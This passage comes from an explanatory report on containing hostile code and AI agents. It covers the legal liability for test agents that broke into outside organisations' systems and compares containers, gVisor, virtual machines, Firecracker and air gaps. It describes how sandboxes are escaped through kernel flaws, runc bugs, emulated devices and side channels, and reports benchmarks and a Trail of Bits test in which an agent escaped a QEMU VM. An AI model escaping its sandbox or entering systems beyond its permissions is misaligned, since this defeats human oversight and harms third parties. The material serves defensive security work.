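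Lawyers have suggested two ways around the problem. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and AI lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim it didn't know that agents do this. That is a strong argument that later incidents were foreseeable, but weaker proof of intent, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that a particular agent is about to break into a particular system.

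A law firm's note, Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), argues that a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's clause on reckless damage if it deliberately switched off an AI model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to an outside network. But the clause covers reckless damage only when it results from intentional access. Copying a database also may not count as damage, because it leaves the original intact and available.

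The Budapest Convention leaves a similar gap. Article 12 makes companies liable when poor supervision allows a natural person under their authority to commit a crime for their benefit, but an AI agent is not a natural person.

Civil claims look more promising. The CFAA lets a victim sue, and the cost of investigating a break-in counts towards the $5,000 of loss that such a claim usually requires. But the victim still has to prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent, and the Act rules out claims for negligent design of software. According to the Reuters explainer, most suits are therefore likely to rest on ordinary negligence. The victim would have to show that the AI company failed to take precautions against a foreseeable harm, and each new incident makes that easier. These claims all depend on the victim choosing to sue, and the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents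 attacked in July, has said he has no plans to.

### What regulators have done

US prosecutors had brought no charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). In September, the FBI director suggested to Congress that his agency would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes, according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). That focus would exclude the known test incidents. Mills also reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubts that changing the law would help, because hacking laws are meant to apply to any technology.

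The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has gone furthest. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information, as CBS News reports in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The demands cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing material, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that the agent is responsible. In The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he compares an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to.

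The FTC enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and it generally doesn't have to prove that a company intended harm. This avoids the main obstacle under the CFAA. But the known victims of the test incidents are mostly organisations, so the FTC would have to show that consumers were also harmed, or that a company misled consumers about its safeguards. As of 1 October, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026).

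Any of these cases would depend on records that the tester holds. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed old test runs in July, although the earliest dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to require notice of such incidents in their contracts with AI and testing suppliers, but a stranger whose system an agent enters has no contract with anyone involved. Until a court or legislature creates a clear duty to tell that stranger, the tester should accept one voluntarily by reading the logs during the test and contacting anyone affected immediately.

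## Sandboxes that share the host's kernel

A harmful program's chance of escaping depends largely on how its sandbox works. The lightest sandboxes run the program on the host's operating system and restrict what the kernel will do for it. They start almost instantly and use little memory, but most are only as reliable as the kernel.

To compare them, suppose the script that renames photographs also tries to open passwords.db, a file in the user's home directory where a browser keeps saved passwords. The script puts the file's name in its own memory and makes a system call that gives the kernel the address of that name. The kernel follows the name through the folders until it finds the file, then checks whether the user may read it. If so, it returns a *file descriptor*, a number the script then uses to read the file. Without a sandbox, the request succeeds because the user owns the file.

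### System call filters

Seccomp, a Linux feature, can stop the request at the first step. Whoever starts the script installs a filter, and the kernel runs it on every system call the script makes. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists the possible results, which include carrying out the call, logging it, returning an error and killing the program. The filter also applies to any program the script starts.

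The filter receives only the number of the system call and its raw arguments. For an open request, one argument is the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there, so it can't block passwords.db while allowing photo.jpg. The kernel's developers chose this limit deliberately, because a program could otherwise change the name after the filter checked it and before the kernel opened the file.

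Some programs can work with every open request refused. An image decoder, for example, can read a picture that another program has already opened and passed to it as a descriptor. The renaming script has to find and rename files itself, so seccomp alone can't protect the passwords from it. According to the documentation, system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Filtering mainly reduces the attack surface, because a program can't exploit a flaw in kernel code it can't call.

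### Rules about files

Landlock, another Linux feature, makes its decision after the kernel has located the file. The script's rules might allow it to read and write anything in the photograph folder. Since passwords.db is somewhere else, Landlock refuses the request and the script receives an error. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that a program doesn't need administrator rights to put itself under Landlock rules. The program can add more rules later but never remove any, and the programs it starts inherit them.

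Landlock blocks by default only the kinds of action that the developer lists. If the developer forgets to list deletion, the script can still delete any file that its user can. Older kernels support fewer kinds of rule, and Salaün recommends that programs apply whichever ones the kernel supports. This gives some protection, but the same program may be less well confined on an older machine. Network rules specify a port (a numbered channel for one type of service) but not a destination, so a script with access to the port for secure websites could send the photographs to any server that accepts connections on it.

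### Namespaces and bubblewrap

A Linux namespace hides the password file instead of refusing access to it. According to the manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace gives the programs inside it what appears to be their own copy of a system resource. The eight types cover resources such as network connections, process numbers and user identities. A *mount namespace* gives the script its own tree of folders. If that tree contains only the photographs, the kernel looks for passwords.db there and reports that no such file exists.

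Bubblewrap is a small tool for building sandboxes out of these features. It starts with an empty file system in memory and adds only the folders that the user lists, according to Arch Linux's *BWRAP(1)*. It can also cut the sandboxed program off from the network and install seccomp filters.

According to Bubblewrap's documentation, the protection depends entirely on the options the user chooses, and the tool isn't a ready-made sandbox. If a user gives the sandbox access to the whole home directory because the script failed without it, the script can also read passwords.db. Sharing even a single item can be dangerous. For example, the documentation warns that a program connected to the desktop's messaging service may be able to run commands outside the sandbox.

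### Seatbelt on macOS

Apple's equivalent is a kernel component called Sandbox, also known as Seatbelt. *Sandboxing on macOS* (2024) explains that the macOS kernel has around 300 points where a security component can approve or deny an operation. When the script tries to open passwords.db, Seatbelt checks Apple's policy for all programs and then the script's own policy. If neither forbids the request, the kernel continues with its usual checks. Otherwise the script receives the error "operation not permitted". Unlike a seccomp filter, a Seatbelt policy can refer to files by name.

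Seatbelt can also give a program more access while it runs. Many Mac apps can read a user's document only after the user selects it in the system's Open window, so the developer doesn't have to predict which documents the app will need.

The libraries that come with macOS cause more trouble, because they open files of their own and Apple changes them between releases. *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, by kerrnel and rsesek, two developers of Chromium (the open-source browser behind Google Chrome), discusses the trade-off. A strict policy may break the program after an update, while a permissive one lets an attacker reach more of the system.

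### Containers

A container packages a program with its own tree of files and runs it under several of these restrictions at once. From inside it resembles a separate computer, but to the host it is a group of ordinary processes. The security guide for Docker, a popular container system, describes three main components:

- **Namespaces** give the container its own files, process list and network. The kernel looks for passwords.db among the container's files and doesn't find it.
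- **Control groups** limit how much memory, processor time and disk activity the container can use. They prevent a program from bringing down the host by using everything up, but they don't protect data.
- **Capabilities** divide an administrator's powers into separate permissions, of which Docker grants only a short allowlist. An administrator inside the container can't add code to the kernel, for example.

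Docker also installs a seccomp filter that blocks around 44 of more than 300 system calls. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective"; a stricter one would break more programs.

These defaults help only if the operator doesn't override them. If the operator shares the user's home directory with the container so that the script can reach the photographs, the script can also see the password file, and only ordinary file permissions protect it. Those permissions may not be enough, because the administrator account inside a container is by default the same as the host's. Docker can map it to an account without special rights, but the operator has to turn that on.

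Giving a container access to Docker itself is even more dangerous. Docker's background service, which creates containers, normally runs as the host's administrator, and anyone who can send it commands can create a container that shares the host's entire disk. A container that can reach this service therefore offers almost no protection against a hostile program.

### Flaws in the software that builds containers

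Even a carefully configured container depends on the program that sets it up. Docker and many other systems use one called runc, which normally runs with administrator rights on the host.

CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in runc, let a specially prepared container escape to the host's files. According to Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, runc had left open a descriptor for a directory on the host. The container could reach the host's files through that descriptor, even though its namespaces still hid them from normal path lookups.

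In November 2025, the maintainers of runc fixed three more flaws. In each, runc did not properly check that a file it used during set-up was the right one, so a malicious container could redirect it to another. The possible consequences included crashing the host and taking control of it. In July 2025, NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its software for giving containers access to graphics processors that could give a malicious container administrator rights on the host.

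Updating runc and NVIDIA's software fixes these flaws but doesn't correct an operator's configuration mistakes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading AI models could escape weakly configured containers in SandboxEscapeBench, a set of deliberately vulnerable containers. Claude Mythos Preview later scored at or near the maximum on the benchmark's public version.

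### Why a kernel flaw defeats all of these sandboxes

The kernel keeps a record of each program's filters, rules, namespaces and capabilities in its own memory. If a flaw in an unrelated part of the kernel lets the script change that memory, the script can make itself an administrator and remove its restrictions, and its request for passwords.db then succeeds. It doesn't have to bypass each restriction separately, because the same kernel enforces all of them. If the script started in a container, it can also reach every other container on the machine.

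Several serious kernel flaws became public in 2026, including Copy Fail, which attackers exploited. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026) reports that Copy Fail's successor, Dirty Frag, could give an ordinary user administrator access on most versions of Linux. Dirty Frag combined two flaws, the older of which entered the kernel in a January 2017 code change. Developers found another flaw in that change in 2022 but missed this one.

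A very small mistake in the shared kernel can let code escape the sandbox. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes CVE-2026-23111, a flaw in the kernel's firewall code. One misplaced exclamation mark reversed a test, which allowed an ordinary user to become an administrator and leave a container. The developers fixed it in February by changing a single line. A security company published a full technical description in June, which put anyone who had not updated at much greater risk.

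A container's restrictions can put some kernel flaws out of reach. An AI system built by the security company XBOW found a flaw that only programs with the capability to administer the network could exploit, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. Docker doesn't grant that capability by default. Filters are less useful against flaws in functions that most programs need. Researchers at Seoul National University showed that a flaw called Bad Epoll could give an ordinary user administrator rights, as reported by gHale (2026), in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*. Epoll is a standard way for Linux programs to wait for input, and blocking it would break many of them.

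Namespaces can even increase the risk. By default, Linux lets any user create a *user namespace* and gives them every capability inside it. Those capabilities don't apply outside the namespace, but they give the user access to kernel code otherwise reserved for administrators. One of Dirty Frag's two flaws depended on this access. Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, blocked it, but the second flaw could be exploited there without a new namespace. The version of Landlock that Salaün describes can restrict namespaces and capabilities, and bubblewrap has an option to stop a sandboxed program from creating further user namespaces.

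Cybernews quotes a warning from Depthfirst, an AI security company, that containers are no longer a safe boundary. The company counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of the year, but that number exaggerates the danger. The kernel's developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and most of these bugs would never let a program escape a container. The flaw XBOW discovered is a better reason for concern. It was in code that few people had examined, originally for IBM mainframes, and a redesign had since made it possible to run that code on ordinary computers.

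A well-configured container is a reasonable choice for faulty code, or for untrusted code on a machine with nothing valuable on it. It is a poor choice for hostile code on a machine that holds other people's data, because a single kernel flaw would expose all of it.

### Isolation inside a program

Another approach prevents untrusted code from making system calls at all. It began with extensions, such as a third-party add-on for a database. Running the add-on in a separate process is slow if it communicates constantly with the database, but in the same process it can normally access all the database's memory. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, solved this by modifying the add-on's machine code so that it could write only to its own region of memory.

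Suppose that region consists of addresses 160 to 175. In binary, these are the eight-digit numbers that begin with 1010. The add-on tries to write to address 115, which belongs to the database:

1. The address in binary is 0111 0011.
2. An added instruction sets the first four digits to zero, giving 0000 0011.
3. A second added instruction sets them to 1010, giving 1010 0011, which is 163.

The write goes to address 163, so the add-on may damage its own data but can't change the database's. An address already in the region stays the same. The add-on could skip the added instructions by jumping straight to the write. To guard against this, the researchers reserved a storage slot in the processor for the adjusted address and allowed only the added instructions to change it, so the slot always contains an address in the add-on's own region.

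Confining writes and jumps in this way slowed programs by about 4% on average. Confining reads as well raised the slowdown to around 20%. Confining only writes and jumps stops a faulty add-on from corrupting the database, but a hostile one could still read any passwords the database had in memory.

WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that all major browsers support, builds on this idea and confines reads too. A WebAssembly program's addresses count from the start of its own memory. If that memory has 65,536 bytes and the program tries to read address 70,000, the software running it, called the *runtime*, stops it. Many runtimes set aside every address that the program could express and leave the unused ones inaccessible, so the processor detects the error with almost no slowdown.

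The WebAssembly version of the renaming script has no instruction for making a system call and can only call functions that the runtime provides. If none of them opens files, the script can't request passwords.db. If one opens files only in the photograph folder, that function rejects a request for passwords.db. The script also has far fewer ways to reach a kernel flaw.

However, the compiler that turns WebAssembly into machine code is now part of the trusted computing base. In 2021 the developers of one such compiler, Cranelift, fixed a bug that could let a program reach memory outside its own region. WebAssembly also slows programs down. *Not So Fast* (Jangda et al., 2019) found that a standard set of programs ran on average 45% slower as WebAssembly in Firefox than as ordinary machine code, and 55% slower in Chrome. Browsers have improved since then. The approach also works only for programs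 compiled to WebAssembly, which rules out most malware samples and many existing applications.

### gVisor

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, runs ordinary Linux programs but keeps most of their system calls away from the host's kernel. A separate program called the Sentry handles them instead, using its own versions of many kernel functions. When the script tries to open passwords.db, gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry. The Sentry looks in the sandbox's own tree of files and reports that the file doesn't exist. The host's kernel never receives the request.

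The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some tasks, such as obtaining memory, but a seccomp filter limits it to a small set of system calls. To escape, a hostile program would generally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit a kernel flaw through those calls, which is much harder than escaping from a normal container. For example, a hostile program probably could not have reached the firewall flaw from February 2026, because the Sentry has its own network code.

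This protection slows programs down. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) found that gVisor took 2.2 times as long as a standard container to make simple system calls, 2.8 times as long to download large files, and 216 times as long to open a file. The last figure is out of date. The Sentry then had to send each request to a separate helper program, but Google has since given it a more direct way to open permitted files.

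Even the old figure would hardly matter for the renaming script. If opening a file normally takes two microseconds, 216 times that is 0.43 milliseconds, so 10,000 photographs would take about four seconds longer. A busy database could slow down a lot, but a program that mostly calculates would be barely affected because it makes few system calls. Some programs don't run at all, since the Sentry doesn't support everything Linux does. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest AI providers typically use gVisor or microVMs (small virtual machines), while much open-source agent software relies on standard Docker containers.

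### Browsers

Browsers combine several of these methods. Chromium's main process can access the user's files, while separate helper processes handle riskier jobs. The helper that runs a web page's code is called a *renderer*. Chromium's *osx sandboxing design* assumes that an attacker could take over a sandboxed process at any time, and aims to give that process as little access as possible.

A malicious page that tries to read passwords.db meets three obstacles:

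1. JavaScript, the language of web pages, gives a page no function for opening a file by name. The page first has to exploit a flaw in the browser to take control of its renderer.
2. The renderer can then make system calls, but its sandbox refuses to open the file. On a Mac this is Seatbelt, and on Linux it is a combination of namespaces and seccomp filters.
3. The renderer can send a request to the main process, which is able to open the file. The main process checks what the renderer is entitled to and refuses.

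The attacker therefore needs at least two flaws, one to take over the renderer and another to get past its sandbox or the main process.

When the sandbox starts also matters, because on a Mac a process can still use files it opened before entering the sandbox. Chromium's helper processes used to start up unrestricted because the developers didn't know which files Apple's libraries would need. The newer design that kerrnel and rsesek describe lists every permitted resource and applies the sandbox before loading those libraries. The list also lets the developers see what an attacker could reach after each macOS update. As of January 2025, the graphics process still used the older design.

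Separate processes protected the user's files but did not always protect one website's data from another website. Chrome could run pages from several sites in the same renderer, so a malicious page that took over its renderer might read a bank's page open in another tab. Processor side channels, which leak data through the timing of a processor's work, could expose the same information even if the browser's code had no flaws.

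Google responded with Site Isolation, which it enabled for almost all desktop Chrome users in 2018. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, explain that each renderer now handles pages from only one site, and the main process does not give it other sites' cookies or saved passwords. In measurements from real users, Chrome used about 10% more memory and pages took at most about 2% longer to load. These increases are small for a desktop computer, but phones have less memory, so Chrome for Android at first isolated only sites where users enter passwords.

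Site Isolation still leaves some data exposed. It treats all addresses under one registered domain as the same site, so a mail service and a discussion forum on the same domain may share a renderer. All renderers also share the host's kernel. If a page has taken over its renderer and can reach a kernel flaw through the system calls the sandbox allows, it can gain access to the user's files and the data of every open site.

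## Virtual machines and separate hardware

A virtual machine, or guest, runs its own kernel instead of sharing the host's as a container does. It looks to the programs inside like a separate computer with its own memory, disk and network card. The *hypervisor* is the software that creates virtual machines from the host's real hardware. On Linux it usually consists of KVM, which is part of the host's kernel and runs the guest on the processor, and QEMU, an ordinary program that imitates the guest's devices.

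### How the processor keeps guests apart

Suppose the renaming script runs in a virtual machine and tries to open passwords.db. The guest's kernel looks for the file on the guest's virtual disk and doesn't find it. If the script then exploits a flaw in that kernel, it gains administrator control of the virtual machine, which contains only the photographs.

Modern processors have a special mode for guests, in which the guest's kernel can manage its own programs but can't control the real machine. If the kernel tries to, the processor pauses the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, a switch called a *VM exit*.

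The processor also limits which memory the guest can reach. Every kernel keeps tables that translate the addresses a program uses into locations in memory. For a guest, the processor translates the result a second time, using a table that only the hypervisor can change:

1. The script reads from page 12 of its own memory (a page is a block of 4,096 bytes).
2. The guest kernel's table translates this into page 300 of the guest's memory.
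3. The hypervisor's table translates the guest's page 300 into page 81,300 of the host's memory, and the processor reads from there.

A hostile guest kernel can put any number into its own table, but that affects only step 2. The hypervisor's table has no entry leading to the host's private memory or to another guest's, so none of those numbers will give the guest access to either.

This meets one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, because the processor applies the second table to every access. But the whole hypervisor is still far too large to analyse completely. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports about 120,000 lines of code in KVM and over 1.4 million in QEMU.

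### A write to a virtual disk

The host may have only one disk and one network card, but every guest needs its own. QEMU imitates them in software, which is known as *device emulation*. Suppose the script saves 4,096 bytes of a photograph in block 700 of the virtual disk, which is really a large file on the host:

1. The script makes a system call, and the guest's kernel works out that the data belongs in block 700.
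2. The guest's kernel leaves the data and the block number in its memory, then writes to the address of what appears to be the disk's controls.
3. No real device exists at that address, so the processor pauses the guest, and KVM passes the request to QEMU.
4. QEMU reads the request from the guest's memory, checks that the disk has a block 700, and calculates its position in the file (700 × 4,096 = 2,867,200 bytes from the start).
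5. QEMU makes an ordinary system call, and the host's kernel writes the data into the file.
6. QEMU marks the request as complete, and KVM lets the guest continue.

A virtual network card works in much the same way, except that in step 5 QEMU sends a packet of data to the network.

Most of the danger lies in step 4. The guest controls everything QEMU reads there, including block numbers, lengths and whole network packets. If QEMU fails to check one of these properly, a hostile guest may be able to corrupt QEMU's memory and take over the process. The guest then has whatever access QEMU has on the host. The hypervisor's memory table doesn't prevent this, because QEMU runs outside the guest.

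Known escapes fit this explanation. Insinuator's *Analysis of Hypervisor Breakouts* (2013) reviewed published cases and noted that many of the flaws lay outside the hypervisor's core functions of isolating guests and sharing out resources, with several in emulated hardware. Only one group of attacks, on the Xen hypervisor, had targeted those core functions. The VENOM flaw, disclosed in 2015, was in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller, a device that hardly any cloud customer needed. Xen Project's *Hardening Hypervisors Against VENOM-Style Attacks* identifies emulation as the flaw's root cause.

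These cases are old and include only published flaws. KVM also has to interpret what a guest does, and a flaw there can be worse because KVM is part of the host's kernel. One way to reduce the danger from emulation is to move the emulator into the guest, where taking it over should gain an attacker much less. Graf's *In-Guest Device Emulation* presents a research project to do this. A simpler way is to emulate fewer devices.

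### MicroVMs

A conventional virtual machine imitates a complete PC so that it can run almost any operating system. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, did not need this for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs, or *functions*. Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and used containers to separate that customer's functions from one another. In 2018 AWS began moving Lambda to Firecracker, which keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with a much smaller program. Under Firecracker, each function gets its own virtual machine, called a *microVM*.

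Agache and colleagues, who developed Firecracker at AWS, compared it with QEMU:

| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Over 1.4 million | About 50,000 |
| Emulated devices | Over 40 | Disk, network card, serial port, part of a keyboard controller |
| Extra memory per guest | About 131 MB | About 3 MB |
| Network speed, one incoming connection | 23.8 Gb/s | 15.6 Gb/s |
| Can run Windows | Yes | Only after major changes |

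Firecracker reduces its attack surface by leaving out USB, sound and video devices, as well as the ability to move a running guest to another host. It also has no floppy disk controller, so a flaw like VENOM could not occur in it. Firecracker is written in Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind older escapes.

They also chose not to let a guest share a folder with the host, because that would expose the host's large and complex file system code to the guest. With a virtual disk, the guest's own kernel handles the file system. When the script renames a photograph, the host receives only requests to write numbered blocks.

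If a hostile guest takes over the Firecracker process, it is still inside another sandbox. A program called the *jailer* puts each Firecracker process into namespaces, removes its special privileges and installs a seccomp filter that permits only 24 system calls, whereas QEMU can need up to 270.

The small size also makes it practical to give every function its own virtual machine. A server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 functions of 128 MB each. Firecracker would add about 24 GB for all of them, while QEMU would add over 1,000 GB, more than the server's entire memory.

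Conventional virtual machines often take several seconds to start, whereas a microVM can start running its program in under 125 milliseconds. This speed comes partly from Firecracker and partly from a stripped-down Linux kernel. When both started that kernel, QEMU took about twice as long as a Firecracker process that was already set up. Using the kernel that comes with Ubuntu instead added 900 milliseconds.

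In the 2020 version of Firecracker, a guest could make only about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of over 340,000. That was fast enough for Lambda's functions but might be too slow for a busy database.

All these figures come from Firecracker's developers, and none of them measures security. Agache and colleagues set numerical targets for memory and speed but say that isolation remained "stubbornly qualitative". The argument that Firecracker is safer relies mostly on its smaller attack surface. Firecracker's trusted computing base is still large, because it includes KVM and the rest of the host's kernel.

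### Side channels between guests

Data can leak between guests that share a processor even if the hypervisor has no bugs. Most recent attacks of this kind descend from Spectre, which researchers published in January 2018. A processor often reaches a decision in a program before the data needed to make it has arrived, so it predicts the outcome from past behaviour and works ahead. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in its cache, a small and fast memory. Another program that shares the cache can time its own reads to infer what the processor fetched.

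Processor makers and software developers responded with protections that stop one program from influencing the predictions for another. In 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich found that these protections covered the host's kernel, but that a guest could still influence the predictions for QEMU, which runs outside the kernel. SecurityWeek's *VMScape* reports that their attack, also called VMScape, read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes a second on a recent AMD processor and obtained a disk encryption key within 1,092 seconds, or about 18 minutes. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long and takes one second to read at that rate, so the attack must have spent nearly all that time finding it.

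VMScape reads the memory of the attacker's own copy of QEMU, so it doesn't directly expose other customers. But the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page warns that an ordinary program in a guest might use the hypervisor to attack that guest's kernel.

Linux now clears the processor's stored predictions before it returns from a guest to QEMU. The researchers' abstract, in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* (2025), predicts little effect on speed in common situations. Gupta (2025), in *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, measured the network speed between guest and host on an Intel processor. In the worst of 21 tests, the protection reduced the speed by 12.5%. In nine, the loss was below 1% or there was none. One test ran 3.5% faster, so differences of a few per cent may be chance. A lighter method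 that Gupta proposed for newer Intel processors reduced the worst loss to 3.8%.

Another attack from 2025 did cross from one guest to another. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used a virtual machine on Google Cloud to extract a web server's secret key from a neighbouring guest in 15 hours on average. They had rented both guests, had Google's permission and used hosts that ran nobody else's programs, so no customer's data was at risk.

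The attack relied on a flaw in older Intel processors that had been known since January 2018. When executing instructions speculatively, these processors could skip the hypervisor's memory table. Cloud providers had blocked the known ways of exploiting the flaw without removing its cause. The attack combined the flaw with a second weakness that developers had considered harmless. On AWS, the same method revealed only unimportant data about the host, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps guests' sensitive data out of its own reach. Neither company's monitoring detected the attack.

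A provider can remove the original flaw completely only by buying newer processors or no longer using the second memory table. Giving up the table would slow guests so much that providers choose partial protections instead. For example, AWS configures its Firecracker hosts so that a processor core can't run two programs at once. *Quarantine* proposes running guests and the hypervisor on different cores. This blocks 24 of 27 known attacks of this type on Intel processors and increases the time for a standard set of operations by 11.2% on average.

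How much this matters depends on who uses the machine. *Rain* acknowledges that such leaks are slow and unreliable, and that the attacker has to share a processor with the victim. A cloud provider with thousands of unknown customers can't rule out such sharing, but a malware analyst whose host contains only decoys has almost nothing to lose from a leak.

### The Trail of Bits test

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* reports that in August 2026 an AI agent escaped from a conventional QEMU/KVM virtual machine three times but did not escape from Firecracker in the time allowed. The agent used GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model to which the security company had early access. The researcher had instructed the agent to escape, so the test measured its ability to do so, not how likely it was to try unprompted.

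The count of three is generous, because the first attempt crashed the host before the agent got out. The result also comes from one researcher using one machine, a development computer with an older version of Linux. The researcher had switched off the processor's protections against side channels, but that probably didn't decide the outcome, since the agent tried a side-channel attack and found it too unreliable.

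Running the agent on the host may have mattered more. The agent logged in to the virtual machine from there, so a crash inside the virtual machine didn't stop it. When the host itself froze, the researcher restarted it by hand. A program confined to the virtual machine would have stopped at the first crash, and a frozen server might have alerted its owner. Running on the host also gave the agent a chance to cheat, although the researcher could check the final attack for that.

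The Firecracker result is weaker evidence than the escapes because Trail of Bits doesn't report how long the agent tried, and concedes that the agent might have succeeded with more time. The agent did freeze the host by exploiting kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed. On a cloud server, that would have stopped every other customer's virtual machine too.

Still, a single machine is enough to show that such an escape is possible, though not how often one would succeed. Trail of Bits recommends a hypervisor with a small attack surface, such as Firecracker, and a version of Linux that delivers fixes quickly. It also advises removing unneeded features, limiting the guest's network access and credentials, monitoring the guest, giving it a time limit and starting each run in a fresh environment.

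Quick updates are especially important because the first two attacks relied entirely on flaws that were already public. A time limit also makes slow leaks harder, since an attack that needs 15 hours on average would usually fail in a guest that its owner deletes after one hour.

### Are the flaws finite?

Trail of Bits concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can no longer contain a capable agent. Schneier (2026) agrees, writing "It won't work" to introduce the company's findings in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

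Others reply that the test found mistakes in specific programs, not a defect in the idea of a virtual machine. Any given version of QEMU has a finite number of flaws, and its developers can use the same AI models to find and fix them before attackers do. They can also delete old features. A commenter on Schneier's post reports that Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU maintainer, said one of the flaws was in a feature that only Windows XP and 2003 need and that ought to be retired.

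The reply is right about code that doesn't change, but QEMU and the Linux kernel keep changing, and new code brings new flaws. A fix also doesn't protect a machine until it is installed there. In the Trail of Bits test, even a fully updated system lacked some fixes because its version of Linux had not yet adopted them. Processor flaws last even longer, because a software update can often only work around them. *Rain* exploited an Intel flaw more than seven years after researchers discovered it.

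Virtual machines may well become much harder to escape over the next few years, but someone deciding whether to run a program today has to rely on the version they have installed. A conventional virtual machine is still a good sandbox for an ordinary untrusted program, because most malicious programs have no means of escaping from one. However, it should not be the only barrier around a program that can search for new flaws by itself if an escape would expose other people's data.

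### Dedicated machines

The most direct way to avoid sharing a kernel, a hypervisor or a processor is to run the hostile program on its own computer. Flaws in emulated devices no longer matter if the program runs directly on the hardware, and side channels can't expose another workload's data if no other workload shares the machine. The program then has to cross a network to reach anything else. Malware analysts also keep physical machines because some malware behaves differently when it detects a virtual one.

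Cloud providers rent out dedicated machines in two forms. On a *bare-metal* server, the customer's operating system runs directly on the hardware. On a *sole-tenant* host, the provider's hypervisor still runs but accepts guests from only one customer. This protects the customer from other customers, but it doesn't protect the customer's own guests from one another. Hertogh and colleagues ran their whole attack on sole-tenant hosts.

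A remaining danger on bare metal is the *firmware*, the software stored in a computer's chips that starts the machine and controls its components. A program with full control of the hardware may be able to alter the firmware, and the change can survive erasing the disk. A cloud provider therefore has to check or restore the firmware before renting the server to the next customer. An analyst who reuses a laptop to study malware has the same problem and may find it cheaper to replace the laptop.

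Dedicated machines cost more mainly because their owner pays for the whole machine even when it is idle. Agache and colleagues estimate that memory makes up about 40% of a server's cost. An idle function in Lambda takes up only memory, leaving the processor to other functions, so it should cost about 40% as much as a busy one. AWS has promised its functions up to ten times the capacity its hosts have, because the functions are rarely all busy at once.

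Resetting a physical machine also takes longer than resetting a virtual one, which can return to a saved state in seconds. If restoring a physical disk took 20 minutes (an invented figure), an analyst who tests 50 samples a day would need nearly 17 hours for resets.

Many people can avoid choosing between a virtual machine and separate hardware by running the virtual machine on a dedicated host that contains nothing valuable. They can still reset the virtual machine quickly, and an escape from it won't expose anything valuable on the host. The main thing left to protect is the host's network connection.

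### Air gaps

An *air gap* removes that connection too. The computer has no wired or wireless link to any other machine, so a program on it can't attack strangers, receive commands from its author or send back stolen data. This protects outsiders even if every other part of the sandbox fails.

Some things still cross the gap:

- **Removable media.** Someone has to bring the program in and usually wants to take the results out. A worm can copy itself onto the USB drive they use. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, spread partly in this way, and investigators believe that it reached Iranian nuclear equipment with no internet connection.
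- **People.** An employee may plug in a phone to charge it or connect a network cable to save time. An attacker can also bribe or deceive someone who has access.
- **Firmware and hardware.** Harmful code may already be in a component when the computer arrives, or a hostile program may put it there. It then leaves with the computer if the owner sells it or connects it to a network.

A program can also signal through a computer's heat, sound or radio emissions. Researchers have demonstrated these covert channels, which are generally slow and need a receiver nearby. They hardly matter for the renaming script, but they are a concern when the computer holds a military secret.

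Removable media are safer when they carry files in only one direction. For example, a write-once disc can bring a sample in, and the analyst can copy a short result from the screen by hand. For larger amounts of data, a *data diode* is a device that physically limits transfer to one direction.

The main drawback of an air gap is inconvenience, which can weaken security. Somebody has to carry every update to the machine, so its software tends to become outdated, and monitoring staff elsewhere can't see its logs in real time. An air gap also makes some work impossible. A program that has to download other software will fail, and an AI agent can't run on the machine if its model is on a remote server.

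An air gap therefore suits a program that can work from files prepared beforehand and could cause severe harm if it reached a network. For the firm converting its old records, an air gap might require little more than a spare computer and a few trips with a disc.

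## Networks, credentials and files that cross the boundary

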